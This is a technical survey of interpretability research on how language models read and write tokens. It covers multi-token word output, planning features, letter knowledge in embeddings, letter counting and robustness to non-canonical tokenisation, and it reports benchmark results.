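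The architecture limits the first route. Each layer's attention reads the states that earlier positions held on entry to that layer, so a state formed by layer 20 is available to the next position only from layer 21 onwards. The last layer's output reaches later positions only through the ID of the emitted token. If the system samples " frang", the next step has to continue from that token even if the earlier states represented "marzipan".

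### When the emitted token becomes the top prediction

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models to find the layer at which the emitted token first becomes the top prediction. Early layers mostly favour common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third at the final layer. Determiners such as "the" first become the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at closer to layer 20.

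A model can rank the correct next token first after one layer and lower after a later one. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports tuned-lens readings for 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The correct next token ranked first for 16.2% of them after the sixth layer and for 39.0% after the last. It ranked first after at least one layer for 47%, so for about 8% of tokens the model ranked the correct one first and later dropped it. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a stricter measure called settling depth, the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays the same through the final layer.

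Gupta and colleagues' test of factual recall comes closest to the case of a word split into several tokens. They gave the models prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and grouped the correct answers by their number of tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer emerged at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Single-token answers emerged at around layer 15.

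This pattern fits the marzipan example, in which the model makes most of the choice at the first piece and can then easily predict the rest. But many of the answers are multi-word names, such as "New York City", and a model can predict "City" from "New York" without any special mechanism for word pieces. The averages also come from different sets of prompts, 409 for the first token and 924 for the third. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer may appear late because the model must also anticipate the rest. Another possible reason is that answers without a token of their own tend to be rarer and harder to recall.

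### From a concept to a token in the last layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) gives an early version of the layer account, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It proposes four overlapping stages: the model combines the input pieces, builds features from context, converts those features into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the distribution.

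Their evidence for the conversion stage comes from the logit lens and from individual neurons. In the first half of the layers, the lens's prediction moved very little towards the model's final distribution. Around the midpoint, it began approaching that distribution quickly, and "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of specific tokens, became common. They were most numerous about 85% of the way through the layers. In the final layers, neurons that lower the scores of specific tokens outnumbered them.

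In one case study, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons together did better than any single-neuron probe and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction, so the choice of this suffix seems to be spread over many neurons. Lad and colleagues also speculated that the second half of a model mirrors the first, which would make writing a word roughly the reverse of reading it, but they left the idea for future work.

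A newer tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), gives a clearer view of the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced it. For each layer, the method estimates how a small change in the hidden state affects the final-layer states at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. Combined with the output embeddings, this average gives a ranking of the tokens that a state tends to make the model write, whether next or later.

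In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. The J-lens ranked words such as "thoughts" and "halfway" highly until the last few layers, where its output switched to the predicted next token. Anthropic's researchers call this final phase the "motor" regime. The layer account predicts this phase, but the J-lens, like the other lenses, can only show single tokens.

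*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extended the lens to concepts longer than one token. One example is a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first infer "black hole", but the J-lens shows only "black", which could equally begin "black coffee". Given the prompt and the correct first token, the five models tested completed the intended concept in 89.9% of cases. The first token and the context are therefore usually enough for the models to recover the rest, whether or not they had represented it beforehand.

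They also ran a test that links split words to output tokens. For each of 500 words that are single tokens in all five models, they used the J-lens to get the direction in a middle layer that promotes writing that token. They then split each word in two, for example "air" and "port", placed it in a fixed prompt, and combined the hidden states from later positions. The result was closest to the whole word's direction in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when they used the first fragment alone or the average of the two fragments.

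A model that reads a non-canonical split can therefore form a state that favours emitting the canonical token. This is good evidence that the middle layers represent words independently of how the input was split. However, the team prompted the model to remember the concept and had tuned the combination of states on other single-token words. The test also leaves out the harder case, in which a word has no token of its own and the last layers must select its first piece.

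### Does one hidden state hold several future tokens?

If the middle layers represent whole words, a single hidden state should reveal more than the next token. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in GPT-J-6B in *Future Lens*. In their most successful method, they copied one hidden state into an unrelated run that started with a trained prompt, then checked whether the output matched the model's predictions in the original context. The token after next matched in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a table of which token most often follows which.

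Accuracy for the token after next was highest in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. This suggests that the final layers lose information about later tokens as they specialise in predicting the next one. The run that received the copied state also received the intervening token, so to predict "York", for example, it had both the state and the token "New". This resembles ordinary generation, but it doesn't show that the state alone contains "York". Linear maps that used only the state reached about 25% accuracy at layer 14, where the copying method did best.

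The lookahead is short in ordinary text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on hidden states from three large models and found that accuracy fell steadily the further ahead the probes predicted. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on token frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), using a 0.3-billion-parameter model and an artificial grammar, found that probes clearly beat chance only for the immediate next token. *LightMTP* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several tokens at once have more information about later tokens in their last hidden state, though their next-token accuracy is often somewhat lower.

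Even when a later token can be decoded from the model's current state, the model may not have prepared it. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) refers to two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Under pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later. Under breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the present token happens to be informative about later ones. The breadcrumbs explanation is especially plausible for the pieces of one word, because a state that represents "marzipan" is useful for choosing " mar" and also predicts "zip".

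### Planning a word before writing it

Some tasks require a model to take a later word into account before writing it. English articles are the simplest case, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". Of the five models they analysed internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always wrote "a".

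Hanna and Ameisen decomposed the model's MLP computations into sparse features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. Just before the article "an", they found features for "accountant" and features that promote the piece "acc". Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of "an" where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five raised that probability where the model had been wrong. The effect was much weaker when they held the other features fixed, so the effect does not come simply from "accountant" and "an" having similar vectors.

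Kim and Lee (2026) examined the same choice in three smaller models in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* They found a direction in the token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. It correctly classified nearly all the exceptions to the spelling rule, such as "hour" and "university". They then trained a linear map to predict the token after the article from the hidden state that selects the article. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the actual token in up to about 90% of cases, well above the rate for randomly chosen positions. Shifting the hidden state along the matching sound direction changed the article in 84% to 90% of cases at the most effective layers. These figures come from examples in which the model's top predictions already matched both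 the article and the next word's first token, so they probably overstate performance on ordinary text.

Rhyming requires a model to look further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that suppressing the features for "rabbit" made the line end in "a powerful habit" instead. The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

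Open models show less of this. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, with an uncertainty range of 48% to 78% because they used only five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where only changes at the first line's last word altered the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, but the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

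### A plan for tokens or for a word?

Much of this evidence concerns meanings or sounds. For example, when Hanna and Ameisen asked in Spanish for the sea animal with eight tentacles, the planning features responded to the English word "octopus", so they cannot be stored lists of Spanish tokens. In rhyming, the target can be a group of words. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and also to the line break before a rhyme is due. Ma and Rui likewise counted any word with the new rhyme as a success.

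Some evidence suggests that models also anticipate a particular first piece. The "acc" features promote one, and Kim and Lee's map predicts the token that starts the next word. But neither experiment distinguishes planning the piece from planning the word. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search accepted features that promote either the word or a prefix of it, so their intervention results cover both. A first piece such as " un" could separate the two. It can begin both "unicorn", which takes "a", and "unfit", which takes "an", so a model would need to anticipate more than the piece to choose the article. Kim and Lee gave each first token a single sound label, so their test doesn't include this comparison.

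The simplest reading of these experiments is that a model often represents the coming word or some property of it, selects the first token in the late layers, and derives each later token from the context and the tokens already written. Training on canonically tokenised text would then be enough to make the model's tokenisation canonical. None of the experiments shows that a model stores a word's second and third tokens in advance.

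Copying may be partly an exception. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that some attention heads copy earlier text token by token, while others copy the meaning of multi-token words. The token-level heads can reproduce a word's pieces from the context without representing the whole word.

Far fewer studies directly test how models write words than test how they read them. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used activation patching in twelve models from eight families to trace how attention and the MLPs combine the pieces of a word the model reads. None of the output studies above follows a single word in the same way from a middle-layer state through each of its emitted tokens. In one such test, a model would write " mar", and the experimenter would then replace the earlier state that represented "marzipan" with one for "marmalade", leaving the text unchanged.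 If the next token changed from "zip" to "mal", the model would be drawing on the word it had represented earlier. If it stayed "zip", the model could be working the word out again from the text, or retrieving it from a position the patch missed.

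## What does a model know about the letters inside a token?

A token's ID does not reveal its letters, yet models can often spell. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave three worked examples to each of four models with roughly seven billion parameters, then had them spell single-token words letter by letter. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens correctly, while Amber, an open model with a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9%. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) calls this ability the "spelling miracle", because a model has to infer a token's letters from the contexts in which the token occurs.

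Knowledge of letters would also give a model a general way to connect "keyboard" with "key" followed by "board". Without it, the model would have to learn each such equivalence separately.

### Reading letters from the embedding

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a probe that spells out a token from its embedding alone. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the test tokens exactly for GPT-2 Medium and 31.8% for RoBERTa-Large, a model that fills in masked words. It spelled none when random vectors replaced the embeddings.

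About half of GPT-2's original score came from related tokens in the training set. If the set contains "dog", a probe can guess "dogs" from its similar embedding without any information about its letters. When Itzhak and Levy removed the 20 training tokens most similar to each test token, GPT-2's score fell to 17.9%. It fell to 16.5% when they also removed every token with the same dictionary form as a test token.

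Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested a simpler property, whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate classifier for each letter on equal numbers of tokens with and without it. Words with the same dictionary form all went into either the training set or the test set. They reported an F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, of 93.7 for GPT-J's embeddings and 48.4 for random embeddings.

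That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that it matches the result for the letter "z" alone. Kaushal and Mahowald's breakdown gives 83 to 86 for the vowels "a", "e", "o" and "u". Token length is another problem, since a ten-letter token is more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, and embeddings carry information about length. When Sato and Sasano gave tokens with and without the target letter the same mix of lengths, GPT-J's accuracy across the alphabet was 84.0%, against 88.0% without matching. For GPT-2, accuracy with matching was 75.5%.

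A probe can also use grammar to guess letters. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that recognises adverbs can often guess that they contain one. Kaushal and Mahowald trained a probe on grammatical categories alone and got an F1 score of 61.2, well below the score for the full embeddings. Common tokens were no easier to classify than rare ones.

"Rat", "tar" and "art" contain the same letters, so knowing which letters a token contains is not enough to know its spelling. Hiraoka and Inui therefore trained a nonlinear classifier for each of the first five positions to predict the letter there. The classifiers identified the first letter more than 80% of the time from the embeddings of the three models with large vocabularies, but accuracy fell steadily for later letters. Linear classifiers could not extract the letters.

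These probes use input embeddings. GPT-2's input and output embeddings are tied, meaning they share one table, so its results apply to both. Llama 3's are untied, so its results do not directly show what its output embeddings contain.

Hiraoka and Inui also probed each layer for the letters while the models were spelling. Probe accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then rose sharply, at about 45% of the network's depth in Llama 3 8B. In three of the four models, attention to the original token was also highest at the layer where accuracy rose. The rise does not show that these layers store the spelling. When a model has to write the "k" of "token", it has already written "t" and "o", which help to predict the next letter. In the last layers, a successful probe may only be detecting the letter that the model is about to write.

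### Stored with the word or produced on request

The newest large comparison separates these possibilities better. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They applied the same kind of linear probe at the word's own tokens in a sentence that has nothing to do with spelling, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence," and at the end of a prompt for a property of the word, such as its last letter.

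They compared each result with a floor, the best accuracy achievable from simple facts about the word, such as its length and set of letters. In all 16 models, predictions of a word's first, last and most frequent letter from its own tokens beat this floor. Roughly 70% of that signal was already present in the token embedding, and the signal did not grow reliably with model size.

Asking the question added a second signal in the later half of the network, and this one did grow with model size. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for the last letter scored 31 percentage points above the floor at the word itself and 26 points above it at the end of the question. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it scored 34 points above the floor at the word and 43 at the end of the question. Most of the added signal depended on the question asking for the property being probed, since a different question about the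 word's letters added little.

Acharya and colleagues deleted the question from prompts with three worked examples. The final position still seemed to hold half of the last-letter signal when they compared it with always guessing the most common answer, but it held none when compared with the floor.

Acharya and colleagues' finding that most of the signal is in the embedding may not contradict Hiraoka and Inui, who could recover little beyond the first letter, because the 70% is a share of a partial signal, not an accuracy. Acharya and colleagues also included words of several tokens, and although they kept training and test words separate, the same token could appear in both sets. If both sets contain words that end in the token "ing", a probe can learn to associate that token with "g" without any general knowledge of spelling. Hiraoka and Inui avoided this by using only single-token words.

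### Where the knowledge comes from

One likely source is that the same word appears both whole and in pieces in ordinary training text. Kaushal and Mahowald give these examples from GPT's tokeniser:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| " dictionary" | " dictionary" |
| "dictionary" | "d", "ictionary" |
| " dictionaries" | " diction", "aries" |
| "dicionary" (typo) | "d", "icion", "ary" |

Each row is the canonical tokenisation of a slightly different string. A missing space, a plural or a typo is enough to change the pieces, so a model can be trained on many partial spellings of a word without any non-canonical sequences. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like "dictionary" has more than 200 tokenisations in a sample of the Pile, counting its related forms and misspellings. A model could learn each connection between these tokenisations separately, but learning the letters in each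 token would cover them all, including new ones.

To test this idea, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word embeddings on text in which they replaced a share of the canonical tokenisations with random alternatives. The letter probe scored 63.2 with no replacements, 66.0 with 5% of words replaced, 65.6 with 10% and 62.3 with 50%. A small amount of non-canonical text therefore seems to add some knowledge of letters. They attribute the decline at higher rates to their small corpus, in which more variation leaves fewer examples of each token.

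Models might also learn about letters from spelled-out words, such as "t h e", and alphabetical lists in their training text. If spelled-out words were the main source, we would expect the best results for frequent tokens, but this was not the case. Alphabetical lists should favour first letters, but for GPT-J the probe found almost as many second letters (94.5%) as first letters (95.2%). Neither source therefore seems dominant, though both may contribute. Sato and Sasano say they could not fully rule out word lists and explicit spelling rules in their own training data.

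Sato and Sasano trained small GPT-style models on altered text to separate other sources of letter knowledge. On normal web text, letter-probe accuracy was 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%. They then replaced every letter in the text with a random one, so that the same word came out differently each time. Accuracy was still 58.2%, although it should have fallen to 50%. When they also used whole words as tokens instead of byte-pair encoding, accuracy fell to 50.0%.

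The tokeniser's output itself carries information about spelling. Take the toy vocabulary {c, a, t, at, cat, ca}. Inside a word, the encoder never returns "c" followed by "a" or "at", because it would merge them, but it can return "c" followed by any other token. "a" and "at" are the only two tokens that start with "a", so a model that learns which pairs never occur in canonical tokenisations has learned something about first letters. When Sato and Sasano used merge rules they had designed themselves, accuracy was 62.4%, and it dropped to 50.1% when they swapped tokens at random to destroy these patterns.

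English spelling also restricts where letters can appear. The pair "ck", for example, rarely starts a word. Sato and Sasano cut normal text into three-letter chunks, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe was at chance for chunks at the start of a word but reached 80.3% for later ones, where the preceding chunk limits which letters can follow.

Meaning and grammar also help. A model with whole words as tokens has no clues from inside the word, yet accuracy on normal text was 61.2%. Replacing each word with a fixed random string lowered accuracy to 50.0%. Stripping endings such as "-s", "-ed" and "-ly" before training lowered it to 57.3%, so related word forms explain part of the effect. These models are tiny by current standards, and the balance between the sources may differ in large ones.

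Researchers disagree about whether more spelling knowledge would improve a model. Itzhak and Levy trained RoBERTa's embeddings to encode spelling before the main training. After 1,000 steps, the model predicted text almost exactly as well as one started from random embeddings. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding character-level structure to embeddings improved results on standard benchmarks at several model sizes, mostly on tasks with no obvious link to spelling. Itzhak and Levy only set the starting values, which later training could overwrite, and they measured prediction loss instead of benchmark scores.

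### How models track the length of tokens

Some training text requires a model to know how long tokens are. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. One of its prompts has lines of up to 50 characters, and the last line so far ends with "also called", at 42 characters. The word "tin" would fit on that line, but "aluminum" with a full stop would not, so the model should start a new line if that comes next.

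Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, for each length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages lie along a curve, and three directions capture 70% of the variation among them. Attention heads in the first two layers use the embeddings to estimate the number of characters in the line so far. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter. If a word were split into more tokens than usual, its number of characters would stay the same, so the accuracy of the estimate would depend on how well this correction works.

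A linear probe could read the running count very accurately after the second of these layers. The count follows a twisting curve, rather than a straight line, in a space of about six dimensions, which lets the model keep nearby counts apart without very long vectors. Other attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which gives the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the network, the model combines that number with the length of the predicted next word.

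Causal tests support this account. Removing the count directions from an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the part of the hidden state that represents the current count with its average for other counts, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They also inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Some of the counting heads then attended to "@@" as well as the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

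Acharya and colleagues got a different result for word length. Their probe predicted length no better than the floor at the word's own tokens, but it beat the floor by 38 points at the end of a prompt that asked for the length. The two findings are compatible. The floor is high because the set of letters in a word gives a good estimate of its length. A word's length may also be spread over several tokens, whereas Gurnee and colleagues started from the lengths of single tokens.

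### Counting and editing letters

Letter counting is the best-known failure. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score about 33%, and the models scored close to that. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

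Linear probes nevertheless recovered the count from the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to show that the last layers moved probability away from the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads accounted for about 9 percentage points of this shift and its MLP for another 8. They conclude that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it.

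Letter counts are decodable to some extent, but the 80% figure is probably inflated by word length. Datta and colleagues trained their probes on similar numbers of words for each count and ran no control task. Acharya and colleagues first balanced their data the same way, and found that length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the most common answer, because a word with three of the same letter is usually long. After they removed this and other shortcuts, the probe beat the floor in 14 of 16 models, by at most 26 points.

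The logit-lens analysis also has a selection problem. It covers only cases the model answered incorrectly, so the wrong answer must outrank the correct one by the last layer. A model that had no usable count and defaulted to "1" could produce much the same pattern.

Current models that reason before they answer do far better. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b counted characters after seeing four examples. Its valid answers were all correct on random strings and had an average error of 0.07 on English text. Such a model can spell the word out letter by letter and then count tokens that each contain one letter. Hiraoka and Inui's results suggest that even much weaker models can do the spelling step. Datta and colleagues studied failures in a single pass through the network, which leaves no room for intermediate steps.

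On CUTE, a 2024 benchmark cited by Acharya and colleagues, models could spell their tokens but often failed to use the spelling to edit text. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy on character tasks falls as the token gets longer. In *StringLLM* (2024), fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on tasks with random strings from 21.8% to 66.9%, but the model solved them by writing short programs, so the gain may reflect better coding more than better knowledge of letters.

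### Why a model may not use letters that a probe can find

Extracting a property is easier for a probe than for the model, because the probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples to extract only that property. The model can use the property only if its own layers perform a similar extraction.

Information about the letters may also not be where the model needs it. It is easiest to read at the word's tokens, but the model has to answer from the last position in the prompt, so attention must move the information there. In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues' probe was less accurate at the end of the prompt than at the word. They found no attention head that specialised in moving the count, only small effects scattered across many layers.

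Even at the last position, a probe can read the count from any direction in the hidden state, but the count affects the model's answer only through the directions in which the output embeddings of "1", "2" and "3" differ. Acharya and colleagues found that the span of the answer tokens' output embeddings typically contained only about 7% of the variation between the average hidden states for different answers. The more accuracy the probe lost when restricted to this span, the further the model's own accuracy tended to fall below the unrestricted probe's, though this correlation does not establish the cause.

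How far the models' answers lag behind the probe depends on the task. When identifying the last letter with three examples in the prompt, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer by 42 points in the smallest models and by about 1 point in the largest. The gap narrowed partly because the probe was already close to 100% and had little room to improve. On the counting tasks without shortcuts, the gap stayed at about 10 to 15 points at every model size.

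## How well do models read text cut up in unfamiliar ways?

A model that has only seen "keyboard" as one token might fail when the word is split into "key" and "board". Researchers test this by giving a model the same benchmark questions in canonical and non-canonical tokens and comparing the scores. The text is identical byte for byte, so any difference in score comes from the tokenisation.

### Twenty benchmarks in English

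Zheng and colleagues ran this comparison on three instruction-tuned models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They used 20 benchmarks, of which eleven are multiple choice and nine require a written answer. They retokenised the prompts in two ways. Character-level tokenisation makes every character its own token. Random tokenisation replaces each canonical token with a randomly chosen sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the same text.

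The sampler chooses the pieces one at a time, weighting each option by the number of complete tokenisations it leads to, so that every tokenisation is equally likely. In the toy vocabulary used earlier, "cat" can start with "c", which leads to two tokenisations, or with "ca" or "cat", which lead to one each. Weighting by these counts gives each of the four tokenisations a probability of one in four. If the pieces were chosen with equal chances instead, [cat] would come up a third of the time and [c, a, t] only a sixth.

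The method only splits canonical tokens, so it keeps every boundary between them. For example, GPT-2 canonically tokenises "Thinging" as "T", "hing", "ing". The method could turn this into "T", "h", "ing", "ing", but not "Th", "inging".

The table gives scores on six of the 20 benchmarks with canonical, random and character-level tokenisation, in that order. The last row gives the average retention over all 20, where retention is the score with the non-canonical tokenisation as a share of the canonical score.

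| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science, multiple choice) | 94.4, 92.2, 90.8 | 91.3, 78.7, 69.8 | 85.4, 48.4, 36.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects, multiple choice) | 71.7, 68.0, 64.4 | 68.2, 56.6, 44.2 | 59.5, 43.2, 30.4 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to, two options) | 72.4, 55.6, 45.8 | 74.4, 65.0, 61.4 | 72.4, 63.8, 53.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, written) | 70.0, 69.0, 66.2 | 76.6, 66.8, 63.0 | 70.0, 47.8, 35.2 |
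| GSM8K (school mathematics, written) | 87.3, 81.2, 78.8 | 82.0, 70.3, 66.0 | 73.9, 50.8, 38.1 |
| DROP (questions on a given passage, written) | 88.2, 87.4, 88.2 | 88.8, 88.2, 83.8 | 77.0, 71.4, 69.4 |
| Average retention, all 20 | 93.4%, 90.8% | 87.7%, 79.4% | 73.1%, 62.0% |

Results on individual benchmarks vary widely around the averages. When text was split into single characters, Qwen's score did not fall on DROP but fell 26.6 points on Winograd. With random tokenisation, OLMo's score fell 37 points on ARC-Easy, but its open-ended answers were only slightly worse. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the answers to two versions of a prompt, OLMo's answers to the randomly tokenised version won 47.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

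Retention also overstates weak performance on multiple-choice tests, because a model can score by guessing. Qwen's 45.8 on Winograd counts as 63% retention, although guessing would give about 50. OLMo's 36.4 on ARC-Easy counts as 43%, but guessing among four options would give about 25, so OLMo kept only 19% of its margin over guessing. The same correction lowers Qwen's ARC-Easy result only from 96% to 95%. The gap between the most and least robust models is therefore larger than the averages suggest.

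All three models kept somewhat more of their score when they wrote out an answer than on multiple choice. With random tokenisation, Llama kept 90.3% of its score on the written-answer benchmarks and 85.6% on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer can soon draw on its own text, which is normally canonical even after a non-canonical prompt. The models couldn't do this in the multiple-choice tests because the researchers told them to give only the answer.

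### One split or many

Zheng and colleagues also varied how finely they split the text, using BPE-dropout to skip between 10% and 90% of merges at random. They grouped the results by how many times longer the new sequence was than the canonical one. Performance generally fell as the sequences grew longer, and the trend was statistically significant when they averaged over tasks.

In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tested the effect of splitting a single canonical token in two. They wrote 20 sentences, each with a target continuation, and measured how each of the 526 possible splits changed the probability that the base version of OLMo-2-7B gave the continuation. The median split lowered the probability by about 10%, and 39% of the splits raised it. The worst split lowered it by a factor of more than 50. Among the splits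 that lowered the probability, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total drop in log-probability.

They then took 16 of the sentences and split each one up to 20 times in a row, following 50 random sequences of splits. In every sentence, the continuation became less probable on average as the splits accumulated, but at very different rates. A rise in damage shared by all the sentences explained 36% of the variation, differences between sentences 43%, and the choice of splits 21%. In nine sentences, each further split tended to do more damage than the last, while in four the damage per split shrank. The average decline is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a particular prompt.

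### Tasks where another tokenisation helps

A non-canonical tokenisation is sometimes better for a task than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks on which they expected a non-canonical tokenisation to help, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them.

| Task | Alternative tokenisation | Canonical score | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often a letter occurs in a word | Single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
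| List words whose first letters form a given acronym | Single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The gain in letter counting makes sense, because a model that receives one letter per token doesn't have to extract the letters from an embedding. But single-character tokens lowered the same model's score on CUTE, the benchmark of text-editing tasks mentioned above, from 68.0 to 52.7. CUTE also includes tasks on whole words and sentences, which may explain part of the drop.

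The code result is harder to explain, since describing a program seldom depends on how its words are spelled. Splitting the text into single characters also gives the model many more positions at which to compute. Comparing this with random splits of similar length could show whether the gain comes from the letters or the extra positions, but Zheng and colleagues did not report that comparison for this task.

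Arithmetic gives the largest gain, and the number of tokens plays no part in it. Llama 3.1's tokeniser cuts a number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". The alternative starts from the right and gives "1", "000", "000". One of the test questions asks for 8492079913 + 4877278482:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Value of one unit in each group |
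|---|---|---|---|
| From the left (canonical) | 849, 207, 991, 3 | 487, 727, 848, 2 | 10,000,000; 10,000; 10; 1 |
| From the right | 8, 492, 079, 913 | 4, 877, 278, 482 | 1,000,000,000; 1,000,000; 1,000; 1 |

With groups from the right, the sum works like column addition in base 1,000:

- 913 + 482 = 1,395, so write 395 and carry 1.
- 079 + 278 + 1 = 358, with nothing to carry.
- 492 + 877 = 1,369, so write 369 and carry 1.
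- 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

The answer is 13,369,358,395. Grouping the digits from the left can also produce it, but each group's place value then depends on the length of the number. The first group counts tens of millions in a ten-digit number and hundreds of millions in an eleven-digit number. When the digits are grouped from the right, as in numbers written with commas, the last group always counts units and the one before it always counts thousands.

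The consistent place values are the most likely source of the improvement. Token count doesn't explain it, because both groupings use four tokens per number. Alignment between the two numbers doesn't explain it either, because both have ten digits and their groups line up under either grouping. The new grouping also doesn't match that of the answer, which in canonical tokens is "133", "693", "583", "95".

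These results come from one model, tested on tasks chosen because another tokenisation seemed likely to help. They show that a fixed tokeniser can limit how well a model uses abilities it already has, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### When the ability appears

The benchmark results above come from instruction-tuned models. Base models, which have only been pretrained, behave very differently. Zheng and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo-2 and of Tülu 3, which starts from a Llama 3.1 base model. They gave each model AlpacaEval instructions split into single-character tokens and scored the spelling of its replies by the share of words among the 10,000 most common in English.

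The base models scored at most 0.317 for spelling. When someone who likes to host guests asked for a recipe, one base model began its reply "I aam glade tio hear" and repeated itself. But it went on to mention guests and a home, so it had evidently processed part of the request. Instruction tuning, the first stage after pretraining, brought much of the improvement in spelling, grammar and overall quality.

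To find out which part of instruction tuning matters, they trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on pairs of instructions and responses. They then repeated the training with one change at a time:

| Change to the training | Replies to character-level prompts |
|---|---|
| None | Mostly fluent (spelling score 0.786) |
| The model also learns to predict the instruction, not just the response | Still fluent |
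| Plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels replace the chat template | Still fluent |
| No labels or template between instruction and response | Garbled (0.070) |
| No instructions: the start of each response serves as the prompt | Garbled (0.181) |

The loss mask, which normally restricts learning to the response, is therefore not essential, and neither are the special markers of a chat template. The successful versions all have a prompt and a reply as separate turns, with a visible boundary between them. A boundary alone is not enough, because cutting one continuous text in two and adding the template did not work. The labels "Question:" and "Answer:" are not enough without training, since the base models received them in the earlier test and still failed.

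None of this training used non-canonical tokens, so the model cannot have learned to read them from examples. More likely, it learned that its reply does not have to continue in the style of the prompt. But the ablations used one small model, and larger models may depend less on the format.

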